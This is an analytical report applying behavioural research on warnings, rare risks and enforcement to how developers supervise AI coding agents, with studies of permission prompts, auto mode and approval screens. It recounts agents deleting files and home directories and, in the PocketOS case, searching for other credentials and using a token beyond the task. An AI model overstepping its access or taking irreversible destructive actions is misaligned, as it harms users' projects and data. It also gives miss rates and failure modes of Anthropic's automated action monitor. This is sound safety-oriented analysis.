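*The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) describes the closest laboratory match to warning a developer about something she has never seen. Students chose 100 times between a button that always paid 10 cents and one that paid 13 cents but had a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. Half read, before their first choice, a warning with the exact odds of the loss. The others read it after 50 choices, along with a statement that it had been true from the start.

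By the second half of the task, both groups had the same information. Someone who reasoned by Bayes' rule would treat a warning followed by 50 safe rounds the same as 50 safe rounds followed by a warning, but the students who were warned early gambled less. In the second experiment, which showed everyone the results of both buttons, they gambled in 53% of the later rounds, compared with 80% for those warned late. In the third, where any loss came only at the end, the figures were 46% and 71%.

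A late warning still had some effect. In the first experiment, students gambled 84% of the time before reading it and about 63% of the time afterwards. Those warned at the outset gambled 44% of the time in the same rounds, but the difference between the two groups was not significant at the 5% level.

Habit explains part of the gap, because people tend to repeat what they have been doing. Barron and colleagues estimated that habits formed in the first half accounted for about 80% of the gap in the round just after the late warning, but that their influence faded quickly. Averaged over all 50 later rounds, 70% to 90% of the gap came from people giving a late warning less weight.

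An early warning worked only for people who were making choices at the time. In the fourth experiment, students watched 50 outcomes from each button before choosing. Those who read the warning before watching gambled 77% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate among those who read it afterwards. A talk about database deletions on a new developer's first day may therefore do little if she spends the next week watching a colleague's agent work perfectly. The same warning would probably do more on the screen where she first chooses how much the agent may do without asking. Many new users of Claude Code never see such a choice, because sessions now start in auto mode.

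The late-warned students were not clearly making a mistake, because the risky button paid 11.5 cents on average, more than the safe one. To find out what people wanted, Barron and colleagues gave another 50 students a full description of both buttons and asked them to make all 100 choices in advance. These students picked the risky button for only 24% to 28% of the choices, which suggests that an early warning moves people closer to their own preferences. But people who choose from a description may overweight a rare loss, so this group is not a neutral standard. The experiments show that timing changes how much a warning influences people, but they don't establish how much it should influence them.

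A similar pattern appeared outside the laboratory after American regulators put a severe warning on cisapride, a stomach drug, in 1995. Use fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. Repeat users already knew they tolerated the drug, so they had some reason to be less worried.

Experienced people may also not read a warning at all. The more familiar people are with a product, the less likely they are to notice, read, remember or obey its warnings. Conzola, in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, calls this "familiarity effect" one of the most consistent findings in research on warnings. How familiar people feel is only loosely related to how much they have used the product, so a developer who feels familiar with an agent after two weeks may skim a warning just as a veteran does. A new project or a new model might give the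 company another chance to warn people before they form habits, though none of these experiments tested that.

### One risk per command, per year and per company

People seem to respond more to a number when its form makes the event look less rare. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther studied risks like flooding in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (2020). A house with a 1% chance of a flood each year has about a 0.0027% chance on any given day and a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage. Many people ignore very small probabilities, and most underestimate how they add up. In six experiments with real money at stake, people who saw the chance of at least one loss over a longer period chose the protective option more often.

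Chaudhry and colleagues found that this effect was no smaller when people made the choice repeatedly and saw what happened each time, even though people often set descriptions aside once they have experience. Of the research on numbers and experience discussed here, this finding is the most encouraging for a company that wants its statistics to change what developers do.

The table applies the method to coding agents at two assumed rates. It uses the earlier figures of 20 prompts per session and 750 sessions per year, and treats sessions as independent.

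| Period | Chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 in 2,000 sessions | At 1 in 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| One command that needs approval | 0.0025% | 0.00005% |
| One session | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| One developer, one year | 31% | 0.75% |
| One developer, five years | 85% | 3.7% |
| Ten developers, one year | 98% | 7.2% |
| A hundred developers, one year | Almost certain (about 37 expected) | 53% |

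At a permission prompt, a developer is likely to think about a risk of 0.0025%, which is tempting to ignore. But she chooses auto-approval once and may leave it on for months, so the yearly figure suits that decision better. Chaudhry and colleagues found that people responded strongly to the size of the probability but became less sensitive to it as the period grew. A warning of a 31% chance over one year may therefore work almost as well as one of an 85% chance over five, and few developers expect to use the same agent for that long.

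The wording of a warning also matters. "Once every 2.7 years" expresses the same assumed risk as 31% a year, but Newell warns that people may take a phrase like "one-in-100-year event" to mean the next 99 years will be safe.

The yearly figures are correct only if sessions are independent and equally risky. If all the danger falls on a tenth of developers, as in the earlier example, about 10% of developers will have at least one catastrophe in a year instead of 31%, although the total number of catastrophes is the same. A company that published the 31% figure would then alarm the 90% of developers who face no risk and greatly understate the risk to the other 10%, who each have a 98% chance of at least one catastrophe in a year.

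Other changes to how people receive information have had less certain effects. In *How to Change the Weight of Rare Events in Decisions from Experience*, Hotaling, Jarvstad and colleagues had 489 students draw coloured balls from boxes. Some knew from the start what a winning ball was worth, and others found out only after they finished drawing. Those who learned the value late overweighted rare events, perhaps because they had to keep track of how often each colour appeared and could not just average their winnings. By analogy, a company could first show developers how often agents attempt irreversible commands, and then how much damage such a command does when it goes wrong.

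Making a rare prize flash and sound a tone as it appeared also increased the weight people gave it. But when the rare event was the bad outcome, a ball worth nothing, the same highlighting had no effect on choices. No one in these experiments could lose money, so they are weak evidence of how developers would respond to a highlighted catastrophe.

Cumulative figures make a risk look serious whether or not supervision saves more time than it takes. At a rate of one in 100,000, a company with a hundred developers would spend 6,250 hours a year on supervision to prevent losses of about 300 hours, yet it could truthfully tell its staff that they face a 53% chance of a catastrophe this year. A company that gives staff the risk for a whole year should also give them the total hours of supervision for that year.

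## Vivid accounts of single incidents

A figure such as "31% a year" gives a developer a probability but nothing to picture. A story about someone who lost a project describes the person, the cause and the loss in detail, but usually leaves out how often such losses happen.

### How a story could change a choice

In 1973, Tversky and Kahneman named the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, people heard lists containing 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Of 99 people who compared the numbers of men and women, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous. A widely shared story could likewise make deletions by coding agents seem more common.

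Stories also persuade because they carry emotion and make an abstract loss concrete, according to *Narrative visualizations*. Emotion may matter more than detail. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide to explaining medical risks, describes a study of stories about vaccination in which highly emotional stories affected perceived risk more, but richer detail made no difference.

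If people choose by recalling a few outcomes, a story can affect their choices without changing their estimate of the risk. Suppose a developer remembers 750 uneventful sessions and one story, and the story is 100 times as likely to come to mind as any single session. The story makes up 100/850, or about 12%, of what she recalls, so if she draws on five memories, there is a 47% chance that it is among them. If the story's advantage over a single session halves every month, that chance drops to 28% after one month and 1% after six.

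### Stories compared with statistics

On average, stories and statistics persuade people about equally well. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence* (Xu, 2023) pooled 65 direct comparisons with 13,113 participants and found a correlation of 0.016 between the type of evidence and persuasion, which is indistinguishable from zero.

That average may hide differences between situations. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 61 papers and found that anecdotes persuade better than statistics when people are emotionally engaged, for example by a severe threat, a health problem or a danger to themselves. Statistics persuade better when the threat is mild, is unrelated to health or affects other people. A deleted database is a severe threat but not a health problem, and readers may see it as someone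 else's, so these findings don't clearly show whether an anecdote or statistics would persuade them better.

*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) reports that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025), a meta-analysis of environmental messages, also found that stories increased people's intention to act. If this holds for coding agents, a developer who has seen too few sessions to know the risk needs the statistic, but a story might do more for one who knows the statistic and still leaves the agent unwatched.

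Most reports of agent accidents are text, which could limit their effect. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (2015) pooled 25 studies with 9,330 people and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.063. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed ones did not.

### Fear appeals and advice about what to do

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice by describing what will happen if they don't. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the main meta-analysis, covers 248 samples and 27,372 people. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was d = 0.29, meaning people who saw the frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than those who saw a milder one or none. Messages worked better when they assured people that the recommended action would help or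 that they could carry it out, and when they recommended doing something once instead of repeatedly. The last finding favours advice like "turn on the sandbox" over "read every prompt".

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the two kinds of assurance separately in 158 comparisons. Fear appeals had larger effects when they told people that the recommended action works, but telling people that they could do it made no clear difference. The table translates these effects into a hypothetical case in which 20% of the comparison group would take a protective step, assuming that willingness to act follows a bell curve.

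| Comparison | Effect size (d) | Share who would take the step |
|---|---|---|
| Story instead of statistic (Xu) | 0.03 | 21% |
| Fear appeal about safety (Bigsby and Albarracín) | 0.16 | 25% |
| Fear appeal that doesn't mention whether the action works (Bigsby and Albarracín) | 0.18 | 25% |
| Average fear appeal (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | 0.29 | 29% |
| Fear appeal that says the action works (Bigsby and Albarracín) | 0.35 | 31% |

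These shares are probably too high for developers. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed concerned health, and the safety figure comes from only three comparisons. Many of the studies also measured what people intended to do, often on the same day. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

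### How long caution lasts after a disaster

Flood insurance provides better evidence on behaviour, because insurers record who buys it. In 2014 the economist Justin Gallagher published a study of insurance purchases in American communities hit by large floods. The number of policies rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then fell steadily and returned to its earlier level after about nine years. The risk of flooding had not fallen in the meantime. Gallagher found that the pattern fits people who learn from a flood but later forget it, or who never heard about earlier floods, as may be the case for newcomers.

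Insurance purchases also rose in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities, which suggests a rise of roughly 3%. This is the closest field evidence on the effect of hearing about someone else's disaster, but it may overstate the effect of the news, since people in the same region could also have seen the damage or heard about it from friends.

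### The deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The fullest account is Antipov's (2026) Russian news report, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own, which would delete the old copy first.

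The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. According to the developer, the script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there. It logged 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The rest included files from the folder holding the project's local version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server.

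Anyone can check that junctions work this way. yurukusa, who makes a safety tool for Claude Code, also lists an earlier report of an agent deleting a user's whole directory through a junction. The file counts and the sequence of events come from the developer's own account, and Antipov noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

By the developer's account, the agent was carrying out its assigned task with a faulty script. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* instead described an agent "going rogue" and carried the headline advice "Do not let programs run commands on your machine". Another headline quoted the agent's message, "I broke something", which arrived after the script had finished, too late for the developer to step in.

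A reader who gets past the headline may learn that she lacks a protection she thought she had, because Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not work on Windows unless she runs it through WSL2, a system for running Linux inside Windows. Even a working sandbox might not have prevented this loss, because a sandbox normally lets the agent change files in the project it is working on. A rule against delete commands could also have failed, since the deletions happened inside a script. A recent copy on a remote server would have saved the files stored there, however the deletion happened.

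It is much harder to tell whether such reports change what developers do. Crane's post about PocketOS drew millions of views in late April 2026, but Anthropic's figures show that standing rules letting Claude Code run commands without asking were still spreading in June. The publicity evidently did not reverse the trend, though the rules might have spread faster without it. Some readers may also have made better backups, which Anthropic's figures do not measure.

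### Objections to relying on stories

A reader can learn from a story that something can happen, but almost nothing about how often it does. News coverage has the same weakness as the counts in incident databases, because the press might report ten catastrophes in a year that had only ten or in a year that had 50,000.

Reading more stories about a risk can make it seem larger. *Risks and Benefits of Web-Based Patient Narratives* cites an experiment in which people thought vaccination was riskier the more stories they read about bad reactions. Few developers post on Reddit that an agent updated a mirror correctly, so the stories there are heavily weighted towards failures. But *Narrative visualizations* points out that people often become inured to anecdotes after seeing many of them, so repetition can also have the opposite effect.

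Readers can also decide that the victim was careless. The subheading of Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) calls the deletion "a classic case of FAFO", slang for suffering the predictable results of recklessness. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that Reddit users criticised the lack of remote backups. In a forum thread about another deletion, *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, a user sympathised with the victims but asked "what are they thinking" and described backing up constantly.

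That reply is partly right, because a developer with good backups does have less to fear from a deletion. But backups won't help if an agent sends customer records to an outside server, and they may not survive if the agent holds a credential that can delete them too. Developers may also blame the victim to avoid an unpleasant message. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that frightening messages prompt defensive reactions as well as protective ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired overall, but these are average effects, and some readers may still dismiss the warning.

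Other readers may take the warning too far. A developer who followed TechRadar's headline literally would not let an agent run commands, so the agent could not test its own code. If an agent saves her an hour each working day, she would give up about 250 hours a year to avoid a loss that might be far smaller.

A company can also overreact by writing a rule against the last accident. A ban on junctions would not prevent the Codex deletions that OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to point the user's home directory setting to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. A backup the agent cannot reach protects against both kinds of accident.

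### A story tied to one protective step

Research on fear appeals suggests that a story would be more effective if it ended with one action and explained why it works. Sottiaux's statement nearly does this by saying that the deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review. A reader can check those settings in a minute. The statement also suits OpenAI, because it draws attention to users' choices as well as the model's mistake, and it doesn't give how often deletions happened under each setting.

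yurukusa's page follows a list of deletions with a single command that installs eight safety checks, and promises that this takes ten seconds. That is easy advice to follow, but it promotes the author's own tool, and a cautious developer might hesitate to let a stranger's program edit her agent's settings. Advice can also fail because people cannot carry it out. On the Cursor forum, one user replied to a recommendation to add a list of forbidden commands by writing that they couldn't find the option anywhere.

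A company could test the idea by randomly showing developers one of four messages: the story of the 48,000 files, a statistic, the story with a button that sets up a remote backup, or the button with a one-line explanation. The last message is needed because the button might be just as effective without the story. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of developers who set up a backup would take about 1,100 developers per message.

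Another advantage of a one-time step is that it can outlast the fear that prompted it. An automatic backup runs until somebody stops it, unlike flood insurance, which lapses if the homeowner stops paying. A sandbox also stays on by default once a developer has enabled it, but it interrupts her whenever the agent needs something outside it, and each interruption gives her a reason to turn it off.

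## Rules, defaults and frequent small penalties

A company can change the everyday consequences of careless choices instead of relying on developers to remember a frightening story. If people choose whatever did better in a few remembered cases, they will avoid carelessness only if it turns out worse in most cases, and a rare catastrophe cannot make that happen.

Suppose a developer saves three minutes by giving an agent a token with full access instead of creating a narrow one. Her company discourages this shortcut with a penalty, such as a wait or a form, that takes five minutes on average. The table shows three ways to spread that time across uses, for a developer who judges the shortcut by five past uses recalled at random.

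| Penalty for the shortcut | Chance that five memories include a penalty | Chance that the shortcut looks worse than the narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes, 5% of the time | 23% | 23% |
| 10 minutes, half the time | 97% | 81% |
| 5 minutes, every time | 100% | 100% |

Someone who averaged a long record would reject the shortcut in all three cases, but the developer with five memories would take it 77% of the time if the penalty were large and rare. The last figure in the second row is below 97% because a single ten-minute penalty doesn't outweigh the 15 minutes that five shortcuts save. So the penalty must usually exceed what the shortcut saves, but it can be tiny compared with the loss of a database.

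### Frequency against severity

Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*, report four studies in which 816 students and online workers had repeated chances to gain by breaking a rule. Frequent inspections with small fines reduced violations more than rare inspections with large fines, although both policies cost violators the same on average. This held even when the researchers announced the size of the fine in advance. The advantage was larger when the severe policy's inspections were rarer, and it disappeared when they were moderately common.

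In a field study of speed cameras, Dušek and Traxler (2020, *Learning from Law Enforcement*) followed more than a million cars over several years. After a ticket, the rate of speeding fell by a third and repeat offences fell by 70%. A higher fine had little additional effect.

In *On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement*, Roth, Plonsky and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on a danger that people create for one another. Groups of four online workers played 60 rounds and were shown all the odds. A reckless choice won 1 point 98% of the time and lost 60 points otherwise, an average loss of 0.22 points. A careful choice earned 0 points, but carried a 2% risk of losing 60 if anyone else in the group was reckless.

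In the original game, only 9% of choices were careful. An alert system that shielded careful players from other people's recklessness left the figure at 9%, even though being careful was now clearly better on average. A penalty of 1.2 points for every reckless choice raised it to 85%, but that penalty made recklessness the worse choice in every round, so anyone who understood the game would have avoided it. A fourth version is more informative because it made recklessness slightly more profitable on average than in the original game. It subtracted 1.2 points from reckless choices 95% of the time and added 24 points the other 5%. Careful choices still rose to 60%, because recklessness now usually turned out worse.

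Remembered outcomes cannot explain all of the recklessness, though. Only 15% of players with the alert system chose carefully in the first round, before they had seen any outcomes. The stakes were also low, with a bonus of at most $1.

### Gentle enforcement

Safety researchers noticed the same problem in workplaces. Zohar and Erev (2007), in *On the difficulty of promoting workers' safety behaviour*, argue that workers' routine precautions depend largely on pressure and rewards from supervisors, and less on self-preservation. The harm a precaution prevents is often rare or delayed, or falls on someone else.

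Small penalties can deter rule-breaking if they come reliably. *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement* (Erev, Ingram and colleagues, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment in which 80 students in groups of four chose between two buttons for 200 rounds. One button always gave 1 point. The other represented breaking a rule and gave 3 points, or nothing if the computer penalised it. In some groups the computer penalised one violator per round, picked at random. In the others it penalised each of the first 200 violations. Students broke the rule 67% of the time under the first policy and 8% under the second. The second policy also needed fewer penalties, an average of 56 per group against more than 190, because students soon stopped breaking the rule.

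Erev and colleagues then tried the approach in seven university exams, each held in two rooms. In one room, the invigilators drew up the seating plan 50 minutes into the exam instead of at the start, so they were free to respond to the first attempts at cheating with a look or a warning. Students in that room reported less cheating in all seven exams, but these were their impressions, and nobody counted actual cheating.

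In the researchers' simulations, gentle enforcement stopped working when the chance of detecting a violation fell below about 30%, even if the fine rose to compensate. This limits what a company can enforce. Software can detect almost every session that starts with an unrestricted token or with the sandbox off, and can require a one-minute explanation each time. It cannot easily detect whether a developer has read a prompt, so penalties work much better for rules about settings and credentials than for rules about paying attention. In *Frequent probabilistic punishment in law enforcement*, Perry, Erev and Haruvy (2002) propose that where penalizing every violation would be too expensive, offenders should be told immediately that someone has spotted the violation, with the penalty left to a lottery.

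### When a penalty makes people less safe

A penalty on one risky option can lead people to choose a worse one. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors* (Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues, 2020), 85 online workers chose among three options and saw the results of all three. The first was safe. The second usually paid 2 points but lost 20 in 3% of rounds, and the third usually paid 1.5 but lost 20 in 6% of rounds. The researchers taxed the second option's usual payment.

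| Tax | Usual payment from the second option | Choices of the most dangerous option | Accidents per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 7% | 1.9% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 6% | 1.4% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 23% | 1.8% |

The small tax moved people to the safe option. The larger tax also pushed the second option's usual payment below 1.5, so the most dangerous option paid more than the second option in nearly every round. In a second experiment with 161 people, the larger tax raised the accident rate from 2.5% to 3.6% when the safe option paid little, and from 1.9% to 2.3% when it paid more.

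The small-samples account predicted that a high tax could backfire, but not how strongly. Yakobi and colleagues wrongly expected the high tax to produce more accidents than no tax in the first experiment, and to reduce accidents in the second when the safe option paid well.

Permission prompts make the moderately safe way of working more tedious, and a developer who tires of them can switch to a mode with no checks, which is usually faster and more dangerous. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. It also reports that Gusto, one of its customers, adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks. A company that wants to add a delay or a form to ordinary work should therefore first make the unrestricted mode unavailable, or more tedious than the alternatives.

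### One decision for a whole team

A company can also set rules for some decisions so that developers don't have to make them each time. Ten developers who each run 750 sessions a year together decide 7,500 times how far to trust an agent. If their team lead spends two working days studying credentials, logs and incident figures, and then sets one rule for everyone, the research takes about eight seconds per session. No developer could study the question that thoroughly before each task.

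Planning may change how people weight a rare loss. Schurr, Rodensky and Erev (2014) found in *The effect of unpleasant experiences on evaluation and behavior* that people's evaluations are more sensitive to rare extreme experiences than their choices are, and that having to plan future decisions reduces the underweighting of these experiences. In the earlier experiment on warnings, the students who fixed all their choices in advance also took few risks.

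But deciding once doesn't protect the team if the lead relies on the same memories as everyone else. The five sessions he remembers will almost certainly all have gone well, so he will write a lax rule that applies to 7,500 sessions. His mistake also affects the whole team at once, whereas ten developers with different habits are unlikely to all be careless on the same day.

An effective rule can also look unnecessary. If it prevents every accident, the team sees no accidents, just as it would if the rule weren't needed, but still complains about the delays every week. Suppose the lead drops the rule for a trial month, and the catastrophe rate without it is one in 2,000 sessions. The team runs about 625 sessions that month, so it has a 73% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. After a month without one, the lead could easily conclude that the rule was unnecessary.

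To guard against this, the lead can write down in advance what evidence would justify relaxing the rule. Counting the dangerous actions that safeguards blocked would give better evidence than counting accidents, because blocked actions are more common and show that the danger is still there.

### Safeguards that work without vigilance

If deletions are recoverable, it can be reasonable to leave an agent unsupervised when doing so would otherwise be careless. If a delay before permanent deletion cuts the loss from 400 hours to two, the expected loss falls from 12 minutes a session to under four seconds. A developer who then leaves the agent unsupervised is no longer underweighting the risk of deletion, though the delay doesn't help with leaked data.

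Limited credentials protect against leaks as well as deletions, but developers have to create them, and at Railway the easiest token to create had more permissions than the work required. If the quickest way to create a token gives it narrow permissions, and adding more takes extra steps, developers who want to save effort will choose the safe option without a penalty from the company.

Sandboxes also need configuring, and Anthropic calls them high-maintenance. A company can configure them once for everyone, which spares each developer work they would be tempted to skip.

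Reviewing a plan replaces dozens of small approvals with one larger decision. The software could still require a new approval before the agent uses a credential or deletes anything that the plan did not include. At PocketOS, such a rule would have stopped the agent when it tried to use the token, if software had enforced the rule.

### Automated checks as the default

Claude Code's auto mode goes further and makes most of the small decisions itself. According to Anthropic, it lets the agent read files and edit the project without review, and sends most other actions to a second model. That model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. It checks each action quickly, then reasons at more length about any that look suspicious. It is designed to block, among other things, searching through files for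 other credentials after a login error, which is how the PocketOS deletion began. Auto mode also suspends standing rules that would let any program run.

In tests on real actions, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones. With so few dangerous actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the shared history.

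If the 17% also holds for catastrophes, the check cuts the developer's expected loss from 12 minutes a session to about two and takes almost no time. Five more minutes of her own review would then be worthwhile only on work where a mistake does several times as much damage as it would on ordinary work.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

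These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not show how often either mode causes harm. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious harm, and the system flags all 63. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions but 2,625 automatic ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes are equally dangerous. This could happen if auto-mode sessions run longer and give the system more to flag. But longer sessions also give an agent more opportunities to do damage, so the comparison could just as well understate the benefit of auto mode.

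Users also chose their own modes. Those who followed Anthropic's advice on high-stakes changes approved actions by hand on their riskiest work. This would make manual approval look worse than it is. Anthropic was using the comparison to justify a new default for a product it markets partly on how long an agent can work without interruption.

Anthropic's records may already contain better evidence. The default changed on 14 August 2026 for individual and team plans, while large organisations kept the old one for a time. Anthropic could compare the change in serious harm between the two groups, counting every session by users who had never picked a mode. Assigning the default at random would give even stronger evidence.

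### Rules that users write themselves

An August 2026 experiment shows how a rule written in advance can fail to settle anything. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people, none of whom worked in software, supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to approve each action. A second had a model approve some actions and refer the rest to the participant. A third first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

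The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection, blocking about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for those who approved every action and 54% for those with the model. The gap between writing rules and approving every action was about 20 percentage points after adjustment. The gap between writing rules and having the model was not statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

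Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", which left people to decide when the assistant was about to act. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw, and these approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 that went through. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked nothing useful, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Elsewhere, "never" blocked 11 necessary actions across the group.

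The experiment doesn't show why rule-writers approved more. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, or the categories may have been too broad for a firm answer. Developers might write better rules for code, and they would have more at stake than the imaginary lounge pass in the experiment. The study also didn't test whether a model can block harmful actions by itself, because the model referred all seven excessive actions to the user.

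Team leads should use "ask" rules sparingly. Banning agents from holding any credential that can delete the live database means nobody has to decide case by case, whereas requiring agents to ask first only adds another prompt. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an undo button afterwards.

### Approval screens that show consequences

Some decisions will still reach a person, and a better screen can help them decide. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues studied requests that look harmless because the danger lies in earlier steps, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (November 2026). For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

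Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
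| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point deterioration. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens.

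At 33 seconds each, 20 prompts would take a developer 11 minutes a session, but catching 76% of catastrophes would save her only nine minutes on average. If she saw the full screen only for the two prompts about actions she could not undo, and these carried 80% of the risk, she would spend about one minute to avoid seven minutes of expected loss. Her real detection rate would probably be lower than 76%, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people miss a larger share of dangers when they are rare.

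The screen also depends on software that tracks where each file came from. It detected 89% of 120 violations in a separate test, and a violation it misses will not appear in the summary. Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers could come to trust a confident but wrong summary, and they did not test whether people would notice one.

### Trusting the check because nothing has gone wrong

Automated checks may only move the problem, since operators can learn to trust a check from its clean record just as they learned to trust the agent. If a check misses 17% of catastrophes, it reduces a rate of one in 2,000 sessions to about one in 11,800. A developer's chance of a year without a catastrophe then rises from 69% to 94%, so she has even less experience to warn her. If her confidence leads her to give the agent work on which dangerous actions are six times as common, she loses the whole benefit.

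Having a person review commands as a second check may add little protection. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode would have allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those.

The objection is right about how people learn, but a company can measure an automated check far more easily than a developer's vigilance. It can run the check on thousands of recorded commands in a day and repeat the test after every update. If the check catches all of 300 dangerous commands, the rule of three gives a miss rate below 1% on similar commands. A developer would need many years of sessions without an incident to learn as much.

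But the test commands need to resemble real ones. In Anthropic's own tests, auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data but 17% of the real dangerous actions. These were different kinds of danger, but a company that tested only with invented leaks would overestimate how many dangerous actions the check catches. Limited credentials and recoverable deletion also matter more as trust in the check grows, because they reduce the damage from whatever it misses.

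In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. By then, the developer may not have read an approval prompt for weeks. The next few prompts are more likely than usual to involve dangerous actions, which should make the danger easier to notice, but only if the screen shows why the prompts have come back.
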